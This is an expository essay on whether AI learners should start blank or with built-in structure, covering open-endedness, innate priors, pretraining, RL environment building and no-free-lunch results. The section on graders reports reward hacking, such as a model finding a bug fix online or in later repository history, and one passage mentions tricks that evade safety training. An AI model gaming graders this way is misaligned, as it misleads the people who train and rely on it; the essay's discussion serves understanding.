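One way to generate environments is to choose those that best prepare agents for a target task, such as an IQ test. Clune expects this to work when the agents are already near the target, but to run into deception when they are not, meaning that changes that improve their scores can lead them away from the target. He prefers a system with no target that keeps generating new challenges and solving them, in the hope that one of the solutions will eventually be general intelligence. On Earth, for example, gazelles created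 an opportunity for cheetahs, which in turn created one for the microorganisms that live inside them.

Clune does not think novelty is enough, since in nature faster cheetahs also replace slower ones. He and others developed "quality diversity" algorithms, which look for the best solution of each kind, for example the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. If a variant of the tall robot turns out to be short and faster than the current short champion, it replaces that champion. These algorithms have objectives, but a candidate that is failing at one can succeed at another.

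The main argument that an AI-GA is possible is that evolution has already produced general intelligence once. Evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and Clune's programme depends on finding a process that needs far less. Stanley and colleagues conceded in 2017 that no evolutionary algorithm had shown even a hint of the endless novelty seen in nature, and that even the best soon stopped producing anything new. Clune thought an AI-GA was somewhat more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, though he was very uncertain, but he expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. The second forecast has held up so far, since people designed the networks of today's language models and wrote most of the text the models learn from.

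An AI-GA would not be blank either. Clune says it is "not free of building blocks" and might start with certain kinds of artificial neurons and separate niches for its agents. It also needs a rule for deciding which new environments to keep. Clune suggests keeping an environment if agents learn in it, and if those with experience of other environments learn faster there than beginners, but regards the question as wide open. This rule would also be an objective, although it would reward creating environments that teach agents well rather than any particular skill.

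### Unknown unknowns

Deception is a problem even when the designer knows exactly what the goal is. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) raises a different problem, which is that nobody can write down in advance everything a system will meet. The paper uses the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which is measurable uncertainty such as the roll of a die, and what is now called Knightian uncertainty, which concerns events that nobody can assign a probability to because nobody has thought of them. For example, before the wheel existed, nobody could have estimated the chance of its invention without in effect inventing it.

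Lehman and colleagues argue that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning does not account for such events. It usually assumes that the agent will work in the same environment in which it trained, and it discounts later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for less than one twenty-thousandth as much as an immediate one. Training also often takes place in separate episodes, which gives the agent no incentive to avoid harm that occurs after an episode ends. A robot might finish each task slightly faster by wearing out its motors, because the wear has almost no effect on its reward within any one episode.

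Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues reply that the designer then usually has to anticipate the future. In meta-learning, for example, an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. The designer chooses the range of tasks, and the agent can do well just by recognising which familiar kind of task it has been given, without learning to handle kinds the designer never imagined.

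Lehman and colleagues use an example to question the common hope that a large network will generalise well enough to cope with novelty. An agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It then finds a new species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. Generalising from past examples, the agent would judge the mushroom edible, but a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is new.

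Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach anticipate-and-train, because designers collect the problems they can foresee and train one system on them. They contrast it with diversify-and-filter, which they find in evolution, science and markets. Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, each a bet on the future. Organisms create unforeseen situations for one another, and the lineages whose bets fail die out. This can happen at any time, even after long success. Trilobites did well for over 200 million years before they disappeared.

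This kind of robustness belongs mainly to the collection and much less to any one member. Lehman and colleagues cite zebra mussels, which travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived there. But people notice the species that survive such a journey, not the ones that die on the way. A process that copes with surprises by letting most of its attempts fail is a good model for research but a poor one for a self-driving car.

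Language models are a counterexample, because they are useful in many situations that their designers did not foresee. Lehman and colleagues accept this and explain it by the enormous range of human text, which means that the training data contain something similar to most everyday situations. They cite failures such as new tricks that get round a model's safety training, but admit that these failures change as models change. Silver and Sutton's proposal also answers part of the criticism, because their agent would learn in one continuous stream for years, with no separate episodes and no end to training. But it would still discount the distant future, and it could not learn from a fatal mistake, because it has only one life.

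*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes a middle position, attributing adaptation to both optimisation and open-ended search for novelty. Optimisation suits problems that someone has already defined, while open-ended search produces new solutions and new objectives, which optimisation can then use.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition of an open-ended system. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, strategies or anything else. An observer studies them and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

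- **Novelty.** With t fixed, there is always a later artifact that the observer would predict even less well. For every T after t, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability.** With T fixed, seeing more of the earlier artifacts always helps. If t′ is later than t but still before T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition. The observer soon learns how the noise is distributed, and after that nothing about it gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the second condition, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, met both conditions, at least for a while. It kept acquiring surprising skills in an order that a human could follow, until the novelty levelled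 off after about a month.

Hughes and colleagues use the definition to argue that superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended. A superhuman system is one that would outperform every human at a wide range of tasks. Humanity gains new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so the system would need to be capable of that too. A model trained on fixed data could not do this, because an observer who had learned the same data would eventually stop being surprised by its output. A large enough dataset might in principle teach a model to invent, but they doubt that anyone could gather it efficiently in advance, because what counts as new depends on what the system has already produced.

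The argument succeeds if a superhuman system must excel at making discoveries without end. But many people would still call a system superhuman if it beat every human at every task people do today and then stopped improving. The step about fixed data also relies on an observer who can absorb an entire training set, which no human can do. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on fixed data may therefore appear open-ended to people. They add that a model could in principle combine ideas in new ways if something outside it checked the results.

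The definition depends heavily on the choice of observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but can't learn from them, an engineering student finds them novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. The observer's measure of error also determines which features matter. Someone who looks only at the colour of the aircraft may see no novelty in a new kind of wing. Stanley and colleagues make a similar point about bicycle gears, which are an innovation only if there are hills that somebody wants to climb.

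Human preferences therefore still shape what counts as new, even though novelty search removed them from the selection of candidates. Hughes and colleagues welcome this, giving priority to human observers and suggesting that language models guide a search towards what people find interesting, since these models have learned from human writing. This would make the search more useful but much less blank. Human observers also matter for safety. Clune warns that an AI-GA could suddenly set off a runaway process, and that its products would be less likely to share human values than a machine built piece by piece. Under the 2024 definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people once they can't understand its products, even if it is still inventive.

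### Open-ended learning under a fixed reward

A system can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. A robot might keep inventing more elaborate dances, each building on the last, and still be no better at carrying parcels. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* and offer a definition that connects open-endedness to reward. They work with bandits, the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choices never change the environment.

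Their central concept is the bit-equivalent of a level of reward, which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to reach that level on average. For a reward level ρ, they write

B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ,

where θ stands for the hidden facts about the environment and I(θ; A) is the amount of information that the action carries about them. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep its average bit-equivalent growing at least in proportion to the number of rounds. The agent must therefore keep finding information, and the information must keep raising its reward.

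Ordinary bandits fail this test. With eight slot machines, naming the best one takes three bits, since three yes-or-no answers distinguish eight possibilities, and no level of reward can require more than that. If each machine always pays the same amount, a random number with endless decimals, one pull reveals an infinite amount of information, but nearly all of it is useless for choosing a machine. Even an endless supply of unrelated machines isn't enough, because each additional bit requires twice as many rounds. After a million rounds, an agent has tried at most a million machines, and naming the best of them takes about 20 bits.

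Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit". It is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus random noise. A switch loses 1 on average, so an agent with no information about individual switches does best to leave them all off and earn 0.

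About 15.9% of the switches have a positive value, however, and those are worth about 0.525 on average. An agent that has fully learned the value of a switch will turn it on only if the value is positive. Each switch it learns therefore adds

φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

to its expected reward in every later round, which is the same as 0.159 × 0.525. Here φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1, and Φ(−1) is the probability of a value below −1. Without noise, a single test of a new switch would cost 1 on average and pay for itself after about 12 rounds. Twelve learned switches add about 1 to the reward per round, and 1,200 add about 100. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. There is always another switch to learn, so neither the reward nor the useful information ever has to stop growing.

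Standard methods such as Thompson sampling fail when the row of switches is endless. An agent using Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for everything it is uncertain about, then acts as if those values were true. In an endless row, it would draw infinitely many positive values and try to turn on infinitely many switches. If the designer limits it to a fixed stretch of the row, it learns that stretch and then stops improving. Zhu and Van Roy instead start with a short stretch and lengthen it as the agent learns. Their agent achieves open-ended learning, but they had to specify how fast the stretch should grow, and they admit that this may make the method fragile in practice.

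The rule for the reward never changes in this example, so a fixed reward can coexist with open-ended learning as long as the environment always contains more that is worth learning. Nor does the reward need to grow without limit. In a variant where it always lies between 0 and 1, the agent can keep approaching 1, and each tenfold reduction in the remaining gap raises the proven minimum of information by 4.6 nats. Hughes and colleagues had already used AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, as a leading example of an open-ended system, and it was rewarded simply for winning. These cases favour Silver and colleagues' view that an agent can learn a great deal from a simple reward in a rich environment.

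Zhu and Van Roy's results don't answer the argument from deception. The switches are independent, so the agent can learn them in any order. Unlike the robot in the maze, it never has to accept a long period of worse results to reach something better. The results also cover only bandits, in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment. And the agent knows from the beginning how the values are distributed, so its world is closed in Lehman and colleagues' sense. Although it always has another switch to learn, it will never encounter anything else.

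## The case for inherited knowledge and chosen tasks

Sutton wants a design that contains nothing specific to the world, and Clune wants a process that finds its own designs and tasks. Other researchers doubt that a learner given so little will achieve much. Some would build in the kind of structure that evolution gave to animals. Others would have a system learn from human writing and then train it on tasks people have chosen, as companies do with today's language models.

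### Structure from evolution and design

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. Suppose a robot watches a ball roll behind a sofa. Its algorithm might be a rule for adjusting its network after a wrong prediction. Its format might be a list of separate objects with positions, or only a grid of pixels. Its innate knowledge might include the fact that hidden objects still exist, and its experience is the camera footage. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, a would be as small as possible, and the system would learn everything else from e.

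Marcus thinks AI needs much more than that. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, he proposed building in ten elements. They included representations of objects, causality, a capacity to weigh costs against benefits, and the distinction between a type and its instances, such as cups in general and the cup on this table. LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus later decided the list was too short because it left out time.

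Marcus's main argument is that learning everything from scratch is wasteful, because a system that does so must repeat much of what took evolution billions of years. Some lessons are also too dangerous to learn by trial and error. A baby ibex on a cliff, for example, is better off with a few good instincts than with a flexible mind that must learn by falling. He does not see innate structure as a rival to learning, because much of the structure he has in mind consists of mechanisms for learning.

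Some people answer that evolution is itself a slow kind of learning. Marcus objects that this defines learning so broadly that it covers both sides of the debate, and that evolution produces prior knowledge rather than removing the need for it. Sutton's position is closer to Marcus's than it first appears, since his robots could start as copies of experienced ones. They disagree about whether people should write any of the inherited knowledge.

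Marcus admits that his positive case is the weaker part of the paper. In 2018 nobody had searched systematically for innate knowledge that helps across many kinds of problems, so his ten elements are hypotheses. Evidence that infants are born with an ability doesn't show that a machine needs it built in, because a machine may be able to learn from sources that infants lack, such as billions of pages of text.

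In *A Better Lesson*, his 2019 reply to Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that learning systems have moved the human work elsewhere, not removed it. One image network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but a network can't easily recover a sign's real colour from pixels that change with the light. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn the correction. Brooks counts the second option as building in knowledge just as much as the first, and says the same of designing the network and its training. He concludes that researchers should compare everything each approach requires, including human ingenuity, electricity and money.

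Brooks is right that the work doesn't disappear, but some of it can be reused far more widely. A stage that corrects for lighting helps only with vision. As the AI researcher Shunyu Yao points out in *The Second Half* (2025), the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first succeeded at translation and then spread to vision and reinforcement learning. Brooks also warned that computation would become unaffordable as chips improved more slowly, but the largest companies have so far paid for it. In a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026, roughly double the year before. Those sums support another of Brooks's complaints, that university departments can't afford this kind of research.

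### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone can't show whether a system is intelligent, because developers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can reasonably infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have learned it using general abilities, but we can't infer the same about a program that its designers built for chess.

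Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they didn't know in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

The difficulty of generalising has a formula of its own. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces s, and H(s | t) the length of the shortest program that produces s when it is given t. Then

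generalisation difficulty = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

where "solution" is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and "training solution" is the shortest one that does perfectly in training. Suppose a controller for a house trains only in winter, when turning on the heating is always right. The shortest perfect program is "always heat". The test covers the whole year, so the controller also needs to know when to stop heating and when to cool. If the full program takes 100 bits, and "always heat" leaves 90 of them still to be supplied, the difficulty is 0.9. If the training had covered a full year and the simplest program that fitted it also passed the test, the difficulty would be 0.

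No general method can compute H, so the formula works better as a definition than as a measuring tool. It still shows why a score means little unless people know what the system started with and what it practised. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence.

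Chollet thinks a fair test would give everyone the same starting knowledge. Developmental psychologists have proposed that people are born with a small core of knowledge about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and the geometry of space. Chollet wants tests to assume only this core, and thinks general AI systems should have it hard-coded. In his view, such priors make human learning possible rather than limit it.

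Chollet's puzzle test, ARC, is built on this plan. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Nicky Case and Nora Danger tried hard-coding directly in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program has no neural network and looks for rules using hand-written detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the test's second version, at a cost of $0.000035 each, so built-in priors can clearly make learning cheap. But large language models have scored well above that on the second version without hand-written detectors, so a higher score does not require hard-coding. Chollet's definition leaves open how much of their success came from the data their developers gave them.

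### Are people generalists?

Chollet also argues that human intelligence is less general than it seems. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, a task that resembles the navigation their ancestors did. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer rules.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and drop the word "general". One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, who is good at chess only by human standards, since programs on ordinary computers now play far better. People adapt impressively within the range of tasks that mattered to their survival, but they overlook other tasks because they can't see their own blind spots.

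Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment. They argue that the brain is instead general, meaning that it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. Even if the brain could in principle learn anything computable, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

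This answer counts all possible problems equally. Nearly all of them are patternless tables of inputs and outputs that nobody would want to learn, so a person who can't learn them might still be very general across problems that have structure. The paper's argument from limited resources is better. A system that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks will usually do each of them less well than a specialist, and training on one task can damage performance on another. DeepMind designed and trained AlphaFold only to predict the shapes of proteins, and it succeeded. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match AlphaFold, unless the system contained specialised parts. That exception weakens their conclusion, because one large model with specialised parts could then do both jobs.

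They propose a different goal for the field, an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure its success by how fast it learns. They accept Sutton's lesson that engineers will need to put in less and less knowledge about proteins, but say a protein-folding system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. So someone can reject built-in knowledge and still want chosen tasks. Somebody also has to decide which tasks are useful, and the paper leaves that open.

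### Knowledge from human text

LeCun's group wants systems to acquire general knowledge through self-supervised learning. A program hides part of the data and trains the system to predict it from the rest, so the correct answers come from the data. Language models do this with text, but the group would prefer systems to predict something more abstract than the next word.

For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss that training reduces is

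L = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty rises steeply as the probability falls towards 0. The formula doesn't mention any task. It applies equally to recipes, court judgments and computer code.

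Abilities such as arithmetic lower the loss because they make some tokens easier to predict. Suppose a page contains "17 + 25 =" and the answer is a single token. A model that has learned only that a two-digit number is likely to follow might give 42 a probability of 0.01, for a loss of −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.61. A model that can add might give it 0.98, for a loss of about 0.02. Memorising answers would work for common sums, but a method for adding also covers the about 800 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, most of which a model will not have seen in training.

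A model can learn translation in the same way. Suppose a web page gives the English sentence "The cat is sleeping on the carpet" followed by its French version, and the model must predict the word after "Le chat dort sur le". From the French alone, the cat could be on a bed, a sofa or a carpet, and "tapis" might get a probability of 0.1. A model that can use the English might raise this to 0.9 and cut the penalty from 2.30 to 0.11. Nobody had to write an objective for translation, because people had already put translated pages on the web.

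The pressure to learn a skill depends on how often the text requires it. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by less than 0.00005. The objective also favours whatever people are likely to write, so if most pages on a subject repeat an error, the best prediction repeats it too. Next-token prediction is therefore a general objective, but much of the specification comes from the text, which people wrote for their own purposes and developers then selected.

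Yao gives a historical argument for starting from this kind of knowledge. Reinforcement learning researchers used to concentrate on the algorithm and started nearly all their experiments from scratch. OpenAI then tried turning games, websites and whole computers into training environments. Its agents mastered the video game Dota, but they never came close to using a computer or the web, and what they learned in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao thinks they lacked prior knowledge, which language models later acquired through training that did not involve reinforcement learning.

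Pretraining alone was not sufficient. In 2019 Yao added reinforcement learning to an early language model to play text adventures. The agent needed millions of steps to learn a single game and couldn't transfer its skill to a new one. Yao credits the later breakthrough to letting agents think in words before acting. In classical theory, this should make learning harder. Someone choosing between two boxes, one of which holds $1 million, can expect $500,000 on average, but adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces that to zero. Thoughts are like empty boxes because they don't directly change anything in the world. Yao's explanation, which he admits is incomplete, is that a model pretrained on language already tends to produce thoughts that help.

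### Building tasks and graders

After pretraining, developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that somebody has specified. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these tasks, at start-ups and at AI laboratories. A task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. The environment determines what the model can do and what happens when it does it. Their examples include:

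| Environment | Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| A code repository with failing tests | Fix the bug | The tests now pass |
| A copy of Airbnb | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates | The final answer |
| A copy of Excel | Make a pivot table of revenue by region | Agreement with a reference solution |

The model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts' scores. Suppose two of eight attempts at fixing a bug pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two attempts above the average, and less likely to repeat what it did in the other six. When all eight attempts get the same score, none is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. Builders therefore have to choose tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes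 fails. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task when the success rate reached about 70%.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of the messaging program Slack costs about $300,000. Laboratories pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. A person with knowledge of Fleet's fundraising told The Information that the start-up, which sells environments, grew its annualized revenue from $1 million to more than $60 million in less than a year.

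Laboratories make some environments themselves, and software companies help to build others around their own products. Much of the rest comes from specialised start-ups and from firms that used to sell human-labelled data. Stanciuc's *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (2026) reports that one start-up, Plato, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes a new gig economy of white-collar contractors who train AI systems, and reports that Mercor, one of the largest firms that hire them, is valued at $10 billion. This strongly supports Brooks's claim that the human work moves elsewhere, because experts who might once have written rules for a program now write its exercises and marking schemes.

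The graders are the hardest part to get right. The most common worry among Barber and Denain's interviewees was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online or find the repaired version in the repository's later history. Builders usually need many rounds of corrections to close such loopholes. Even supporters of environments disagree about how models should learn in them. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has invested in a company in this market, as "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically".

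### Feedback without a checker

Automatic tests suit software and mathematics, but many other tasks have no single right answer. Developers often use a rubric instead, a written list of requirements that a language model applies to each result. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, tested a detailed version of this at the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained a model to write small interactive web applications, with rubrics that drew on human expertise. The reward rises in stages:

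1. An application in the wrong format, or with errors in its source code, scores 0.
2. One that passes those checks but would fail when it runs scores 0.1.
3. One that runs scores 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P), where P is the total penalty for the requirements it breaks.

A to-do list application might work except that clicking on a task doesn't mark it as done. If the penalty for this fault were 0.3, the application would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. A total failure would score much lower, and training can use the difference.

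A single score still doesn't show which lines of code caused the fault, so the judging model marks the lines that are probably responsible. When an application scores below its group's average, training gives those lines three times the weight of the rest, and so discourages them most. When a faulty application scores above average, its suspect lines keep their normal weight and the other code gets slightly more, because otherwise training would reinforce the fault. The finished model passed 41.25% of the checks on one benchmark of web applications, 14.4 percentage points more than before this stage.

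The method depends on the rubric and the judge. The judging model largely infers from the code how an application would behave, so it can make mistakes that a person using the application would not. The rubric also gives no credit for a useful feature that nobody thought to list. Silver and Sutton would call this human prejudgement, and their worry that it puts a ceiling on performance applies more to a rubric than to a test that runs the program.

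### Asking for a particular result

People usually want something specific from a machine. An accountant who needs last month's invoices matched to payments has no use for whatever a system finds novel. If the task is stated, the accountant can check whether the matches are correct and compare two systems before buying one. Even Chollet, who thinks skill is a poor measure of intelligence, considers it the right measure when people only want the system to do the specified task. The argument for specifying tasks is much weaker for discoveries that nobody knows how to ask for.

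Stating a task well is also difficult. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated calendar service succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary words. Few users would include exact identifiers in a request, so an agent trained only on the precise version will do well in training but poorly in an office.

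Yao thinks defining problems has become the harder part of AI research. For decades, new methods were hard to find, while tasks such as chess and translation were easy to borrow from people. The paper that introduced the Transformer has more than 160,000 citations, compared with about 1,300 for the report on the translation benchmark it used. Pretraining, scale and reasoning have since become a standard recipe. Yao writes that a researcher's specialized method might improve results on a task by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without aiming at that task. Harder tests don't help for long, because models built with the recipe soon solve those too.

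Yet in 2025 Yao saw little effect of this success on the economy, and he blamed tests that differ from real work. In a typical test, an agent receives its instructions once and then works alone, whereas customer service requires talking with the customer throughout. Tests also treat tasks as independent. A software engineer gets better at fixing a company's code as she becomes familiar with it, but an agent that solves 500 separate problems gets no credit for learning from the earlier ones. Sutton also criticizes systems that stop learning once they are in use. Yao expects researchers to work seriously on continual learning only when somebody builds a test that requires it.

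## Can a learner start with no assumptions?

Sutton, Clune and Marcus disagree about how much a learner should inherit, but none of them wants a learner with no assumptions. Such a learner could remember the examples it had seen but would have no basis for predicting new cases. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained why in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Without assumptions, or inductive bias, a learner must keep every rule that fits its examples. For each of those rules that classifies a new case as positive, another classifies it as negative and matches the first rule on every other case. The remaining rules therefore split evenly on every new case, and the learner can only guess.

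### The no free lunch theorem

Suppose two switches control a lamp. Someone tries three of the four settings (both off, only the left on, only the right on), and the lamp stays dark each time. There are 16 possible rules, since each of the four settings can light the lamp or leave it dark. Two of them fit the observations. Under one, the lamp is always dark, and under the other, it lights only when both switches are on (logical AND). If the two rules are equally likely, any guess about the fourth setting has an even chance of being right.

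In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved a general version of this, now known as a no free lunch theorem. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data. For yes-or-no questions, that average is 50%. The result also applies to cross-validation, in which a researcher compares several algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the best one, so this method is no more accurate on average than keeping the worst one.

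A learner can escape from this by weighting the rules unequally. Suppose that it describes them in a code where "always dark" takes 2 bits and AND takes 5, and that it weights each rule by 2 to the power of minus its length. The weights are then 1/4 and 1/32, so "always dark" has a probability of

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/32) = 8/9

The learner can now make a prediction, but only because of the code, since the three observations fit both rules equally well. If the code used 2 bits for AND and 5 for "always dark", the same observations would give a probability of 8/9 that the lamp lights up.

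### What the theorem does not show

The no free lunch theorem averages over all possible rules, and nearly all of them are patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the chance that some program can shorten a string of random bits by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k). Fewer than one in 500 such strings can be shortened by 10 bits or more.

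Random labels can almost never be compressed much, but Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. Suppose that 50,000 pictures fall into ten equally common classes. Storing the classes directly takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits per picture, or 166,000 bits in total. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 every time, each label takes only −log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, and the whole set takes about 7,600 bits. Recovering the labels also requires the network, so its compressed size must be added. Even with the network included, the total was well below the size of the directly stored labels for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard collections of small photographs.

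Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that such evidence does not settle which learner to use. An algorithm does well to the extent that its built-in assumptions match the problems it is given. If it outperforms another algorithm on some distributions of problems, it must do worse than that algorithm on others. Expecting short programs to be more likely than long ones is the kind of assumption about the world that the theorem requires.

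Wolpert is right about the logic, but an assumption can be broad. He himself notes that scientists argue over nearly every assumption in learning except the one behind testing theories on new data, which nobody has managed to state formally. The theorem therefore rules out a learner with no preferences but allows one whose preferences suit almost every problem people meet. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem in their case for specialised systems, but it lends them little support. A blank learner also remains possible, as long as a general preference for simplicity doesn't count as knowledge specific to a world.

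Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) think the theorem also rests on the mistaken idea that a learning algorithm takes in only data. Many standard algorithms also take in a model, which contains the bias. For example, a program that fits straight lines can find the best line through any set of points, even if a line is a poor choice for them. The method is general and has a justification relative to the model. This is a good defence of general methods, but someone still has to choose the model.

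### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described what is still the nearest thing to a blank learner. Its model is every pattern that a computer program can produce. Its prior, meaning the weight it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data, depends only on the length of the programs:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

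Here x is the data so far, as a string of zeros and ones, and |p| is the length of a program in bits. M(x) is also the probability that a computer's output would begin with x if coin flips chose each bit of its program. To predict the next bit, the learner compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1.

Suppose the data are "01" repeated fifty times. A very short program prints "01" forever. A program that prints fifty pairs and then something else must also specify where to stop, so it is longer and gets less weight. The learner therefore predicts that the pattern will continue. If a program can generate the whole sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. For example, the learner eventually stops making errors on an endless sequence that a 100-bit program can generate.

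No computer can carry out this method exactly. The sum includes infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print x. A designer could set a time limit for each program, but would have to choose that limit too.

The prior also depends on the programming language, as it did for the lamp. The usual defence is that this choice makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can run in another through a translator, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to any description. That addition hardly matters for a sequence that goes on for ever, but a translator of 1,000 bits could matter a great deal to a learner that has seen only 200 examples. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that fewer than m errors are not guaranteed when the shortest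 program is longer than m bits.

An agent that has to act loses even this limited protection. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter proposed in 2000 that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They showed that some universal priors make it behave very badly. Suppose it can play either of two slot machines indefinitely. The left one pays 0.2 per pull on average, and the right one pays 0.9. Its prior gives a weight of about 99% to a world where the left machine works normally but a single pull of the right one means a reward of 0 forever. The remaining 1% goes to an ordinary universal prior.

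This agent expects at most about 0.01 per pull from the right machine, so it keeps playing the left one. It never discovers its mistake, because both parts of the prior predict the same payments from the left machine. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic" prior. The prior is still universal, because it gives some weight to every computable world. The corresponding language isn't obviously strange either, since it can run any program from the original language with at most 7 extra bits.

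The two cases differ because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Forcing the agent to explore would help, but Leike and Hutter warn that it would then have to try actions it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. They also looked for a "natural" language that would settle the matter and found none. One proposal is to allow only languages with a short translator to some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language.

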